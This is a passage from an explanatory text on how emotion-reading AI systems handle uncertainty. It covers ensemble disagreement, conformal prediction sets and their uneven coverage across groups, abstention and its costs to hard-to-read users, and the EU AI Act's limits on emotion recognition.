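Research on facial expressions has begun to separate kinds of uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five copies of an image model on photographs of faces, each with emotion labels from ten people. If every copy is evenly split between two emotions, the face itself is probably ambiguous. If some copies are sure of one emotion and the rest are sure of another, the average prediction is just as even, but the disagreement suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data. They measure it as

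disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the five predictions

where entropy is a measure of how widely a prediction is spread over the possible emotions. If disagreement is high, the system rejects the image and leaves it to a human. If disagreement is low but the average entropy is high, it reports that the face is ambiguous. Otherwise it names an emotion.

This system kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as one with a single uncertainty score when both rejected the same share of unfamiliar images. Its two measures were far from cleanly separated, though. Disagreement among the human labellers correlated at 0.66 with the ambiguity measure, but also at 0.59 with the measure meant for unfamiliar images. That second measure was only moderately good at detecting such images, averaging 0.70 at distinguishing the most heavily corrupted images from normal ones,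 where guessing would score 0.5.

This probably wouldn't help User A much. Inoshita and Ueno created most of their unfamiliar images by adding things like blur or noise to ordinary ones, or by covering part of the face. A's still face makes a clear photograph, and all five copies could correctly label the expression neutral. The mistake comes later, when the assistant treats a neutral face as a sign of dislike.

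Large models that combine several kinds of input are also unreliable at abstaining. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested ten of them on general questions, not emotions, with conflicting evidence from different sources. In the hardest condition, people declined to answer about 98% of the time, while no model did so more than 82%. The models also declined too often when the evidence was good enough. The best of them, Gemini 2.5, is now old, so newer models may do better.

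### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the truth. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) applies it to emotion in voices. For the music assistant, it would work like this:

1. Collect songs for which both the listener's reaction and their true opinion are known.
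2. Score each song as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true opinion, so a bad prediction gets a high score.
3. Choose a target, say 85%, and find the cut-off that just over 85% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new song, score "likes" and "dislikes" in the same way, and include each answer whose score is within the cut-off.

The set will then contain the truth at least 85% of the time, however bad the model is. This guarantee holds only if the new cases are *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means they come from the same mix of people and songs.

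Suppose the assistant is calibrated on typical listeners, starts from even odds that a listener likes a song, and observes one reaction per song. A smile then gives a set containing only "likes", a frown gives a set containing only "dislikes", and a neutral face gives a set containing both. The table assumes that each listener likes half the songs.

| Listener | Sets that contain the truth | Sets that contain both answers |
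|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 40% |
| User A | 95% | 80% |
| User B | 78% | 43% |
| User C | 70% | 55% |

If 5% of listeners are like User C and the rest are typical, the set contains the truth 89% of the time overall, which is above the target, so the guarantee holds. But for the songs User C dislikes, it contains the truth only half the time.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar example with skin images. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, a 90% coverage guarantee could be met with 92% coverage for the white patients and only 62% for the black patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this pattern in predictions for Alzheimer's disease, where overly cautious prediction sets for the well-predicted majority offset failures for patients who were harder to predict.

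Calibrating each group separately is the obvious fix, but someone has to define the groups in advance, as *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) points out. Separate calibration can also widen the differences in coverage between groups. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the target was 90%, and coverage across twelve groups defined by race and education ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Calibrating each group separately raised the lowest figure to 92.5%, but it also raised coverage in groups already above the target, and the overall gap widened.

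For expressive style, the natural group is one person. At an 85% target, an assistant needs to know that person's opinion of at least six songs before it can leave an answer out, and six songs give only a rough cut-off.

*EmoRouter* (2026) uses the size of the set to decide how much evidence to collect. If the set contains several emotions, the system consults another source, such as the voice. If it contains one or none, the system stops and gives its best guess. This rule is sensible when the system is undecided, but User C's smile during a bad song produces a set with only one emotion, so an assistant using the same rule would never look for the evidence that could correct its mistake.

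### After the flag

If the assistant is only uncertain about the person's values, it can play a few more songs or ask about the current one. If the model fits badly, more of the same reactions won't help, and the assistant should stop using them until it has learned the person's style. Hidden ambiguity raises no flag, so the assistant also has to ask some questions of people who seem to fit the model perfectly.

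The assistant can also keep offering things it predicts the person will dislike. Suppose it still plays jazz one time in ten, and User A rates one song in twenty. On average, A will first rate a jazz song after about 200 songs, or roughly ten hours of music. That is much slower than asking A directly, which would take a few seconds, but if the assistant had stopped playing jazz, A would never get to rate it.

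When asking is impractical, the assistant can at least act in ways that are easy to undo. It might play less jazz, but it shouldn't delete A's jazz playlists. A care robot that can't read someone's face could still bring them a glass of water, but it should get a clear yes before lifting them out of bed.

### Who bears the cost

Each of these responses requires some effort from the person. If the assistant asks a question whenever the prediction set contains both answers, it will ask User A about 80% of songs and a typical listener about 40%. User B needs the questions more but is asked hardly more often than a typical listener. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) notes more generally that prediction sets with two answers and with eight can be equally valid but take very different amounts of work to review.

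Turning off the camera would spare A the questions, but A would then have to press buttons to get recommendations that other people get just by listening. That is still better than losing jazz altogether. But letting a system abstain also tempts developers to have it abstain on everyone who is hard to read, because they can then report excellent accuracy for the rest. Developers should publish how often the system abstains, and how much that varies between people, alongside its accuracy.

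Equal coverage across groups can still lead to unequal outcomes. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomised trials in which this happened when people used prediction sets to help them make decisions.

A flag can also become a guess at a diagnosis. Users flagged for "too many neutral faces" will probably include a higher proportion of people with Parkinson's disease than the general population, and a flag that first appears at age 60 might interest an insurer. The guess would be unreliable because many people don't smile much, but others might still act on it. The assistant doesn't need the reason for the mismatch. It can store "don't use facial reactions" on the person's own device and let anyone choose that setting without explanation. Microsoft's prototype led some autistic users to doubt their own feelings, so the assistant's message should present the mismatch as its own limitation, as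 in "I can't tell from your face whether you like this."

### Legal limits in the European Union

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so flagging uncertainty better would not make a banned system legal. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of this ban, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

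The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. Recital 18, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, lists satisfaction and amusement as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Detecting a smile counts only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. A preference learner that treats a smile as a sign of enjoyment probably meets that condition.

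The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of where the line falls.

| Use of emotion recognition | Banned? |
|---|---|
| A school infers students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Someone chooses a language-learning app for use outside any school | No |
| A school requires its students to use that app | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its employees' emotions by webcam and voice | Yes, except for personal training that has no effect on their work relationship |
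| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | No |
| An employer measures employees' boredom | Yes, unless lack of concentration poses a specific danger |
| A system assists a student with autism | No, if it qualifies as a medical use |

The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and monitoring general well-being doesn't qualify. The guidelines say that developers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", so calling it a "reward" probably wouldn't work either. They count typing patterns and eye tracking as biometric data, but not the content of written text, and they don't settle whether the time someone spends on a page counts. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

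A commercial version of the preschool robot tutor described earlier, which learned from how engaged the children looked, would therefore probably be illegal in an EU school. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Abstaining on children it couldn't read probably wouldn't make the commercial tutor legal, because it would still infer the emotions of the others. Unreliability is only one of the Commission's reasons for the ban. Another is that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse.

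Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and a system on the market by then is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so a company that offers a music assistant with a camera must already tell listeners that the assistant is reading their emotions.

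The July amendments also added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive data, such as health information, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A developer could use Article 4a to test whether an assistant misreads people with Parkinson's more often than others. For systems that are not high-risk, the article allows but does not require such tests, and only for serious biases, such as those likely to lead to illegal discrimination.
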